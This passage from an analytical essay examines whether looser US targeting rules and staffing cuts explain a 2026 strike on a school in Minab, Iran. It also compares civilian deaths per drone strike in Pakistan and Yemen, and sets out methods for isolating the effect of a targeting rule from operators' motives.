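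Enforcing the rule would have taken staff and time. The New Arab reported that analysts couldn't update all the target information before the war began. A commander who enforced the rule would have had to leave the unchecked targets off the first day's list.

### Whether looser rules caused it

Before the war, as described earlier, the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm and allowed lower-ranking officers to authorise force. NPR (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut work on reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent and fired many military lawyers. An official told NPR that Central Command had only one person left working on reducing civilian casualties.

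NPR said it couldn't connect these cuts to the strike on the school. The outdated record and the analyst's lost note both date from years before the cuts. The newsletter writer Micah Erfan, a partisan critic of the administration, lists staffing cuts among the causes that Bloomberg's reporters found (Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*), but they don't appear in CCTV's summary. A larger staff might have caught the mistake, or it might equally have trusted the same database.

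One disaster also can't show that the rate of disasters has changed. Suppose that the old arrangements led to one mistake of this size in every 10,000 strikes and that the cuts doubled the risk. In a campaign of 13,500 strikes, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 74 per cent under the old arrangements and 93 per cent under the new ones. Seeing one is therefore almost no evidence of whether the risk doubled. Smaller mistakes are more common and would be much more informative, but studying them requires a strike-by-strike count of civilian casualties, like the one for Pakistan. The rules of engagement for the campaign aren't public either.

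The Pentagon's own findings on the Minab school deaths might help. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the document until after the November elections. The government still hadn't admitted responsibility.

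Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike broke the law of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military failed to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong because one comparison of images would have revealed the walls. It applies more to the armed forces as an institution than to whoever launched the missile, who probably had no way to know the target was a school.

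### Separating the rule from everything around it

When a government tightens a targeting rule, it usually also moves approval to a higher rank, adds lawyers, asks for better damage estimates and makes it clear that the leader is watching. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the new wording and these other changes.

Yemen shows how much the rest can matter. Obama's speech covered strikes there as well as in Pakistan, but Bennett-Jones found very different results in the Bureau's figures:

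| | Strikes before the speech | Civilians killed per strike | Strikes after the speech | Civilians killed per strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | 371 | 1.1 to 2.6 | 42 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Yemen | at least 54 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 23 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

If the standard had the same wording in both countries, the wording can't explain the difference between them. Bennett-Jones suggests that the Americans had poorer intelligence in Yemen, or that the military, which had more control there, applied the standard less rigorously than the CIA did in Pakistan. Raman and colleagues add that crews in Yemen sometimes struck under a looser standard to defend American forces. The numbers for Yemen are also small, so one bad strike could account for much of the gap.

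Researchers can sometimes get stronger evidence by comparing a place where the rule changed with a similar place where it didn't. Raman and colleagues would have preferred this method, with Afghanistan as the comparison, but lacked the data. An army could make such a comparison possible by introducing a new rule in one regional command a few months before the others. If harm then fell in that command before it fell elsewhere, better drones or a change of president would be a much less likely explanation. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of the rule and any training and supervision that came with it.

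The operator's motive is harder still to see. Suppose an operator receives 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which would hit civilians, and approves them all. A new rule then leads lawyers and intelligence officers to stop 15 of those 20, along with 25 lawful strikes, before they reach the operator. The operator approves the remaining 60, 5 of which hit civilians. Wrongful engagements have fallen by three-quarters, although the operator is as careless as before. Casualty figures would look the same if the operator had personally rejected those 40 strikes, whether from greater conscientiousness or fear of a court martial.

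Armies could use their own records to tell these cases apart if they logged every proposed strike and, for those that didn't happen, who stopped them, at what stage and why. They would also need to find out later what had been at some of the places they didn't strike. Most casualty databases only record attacks that took place, so they leave out every decision in which an operator held back.
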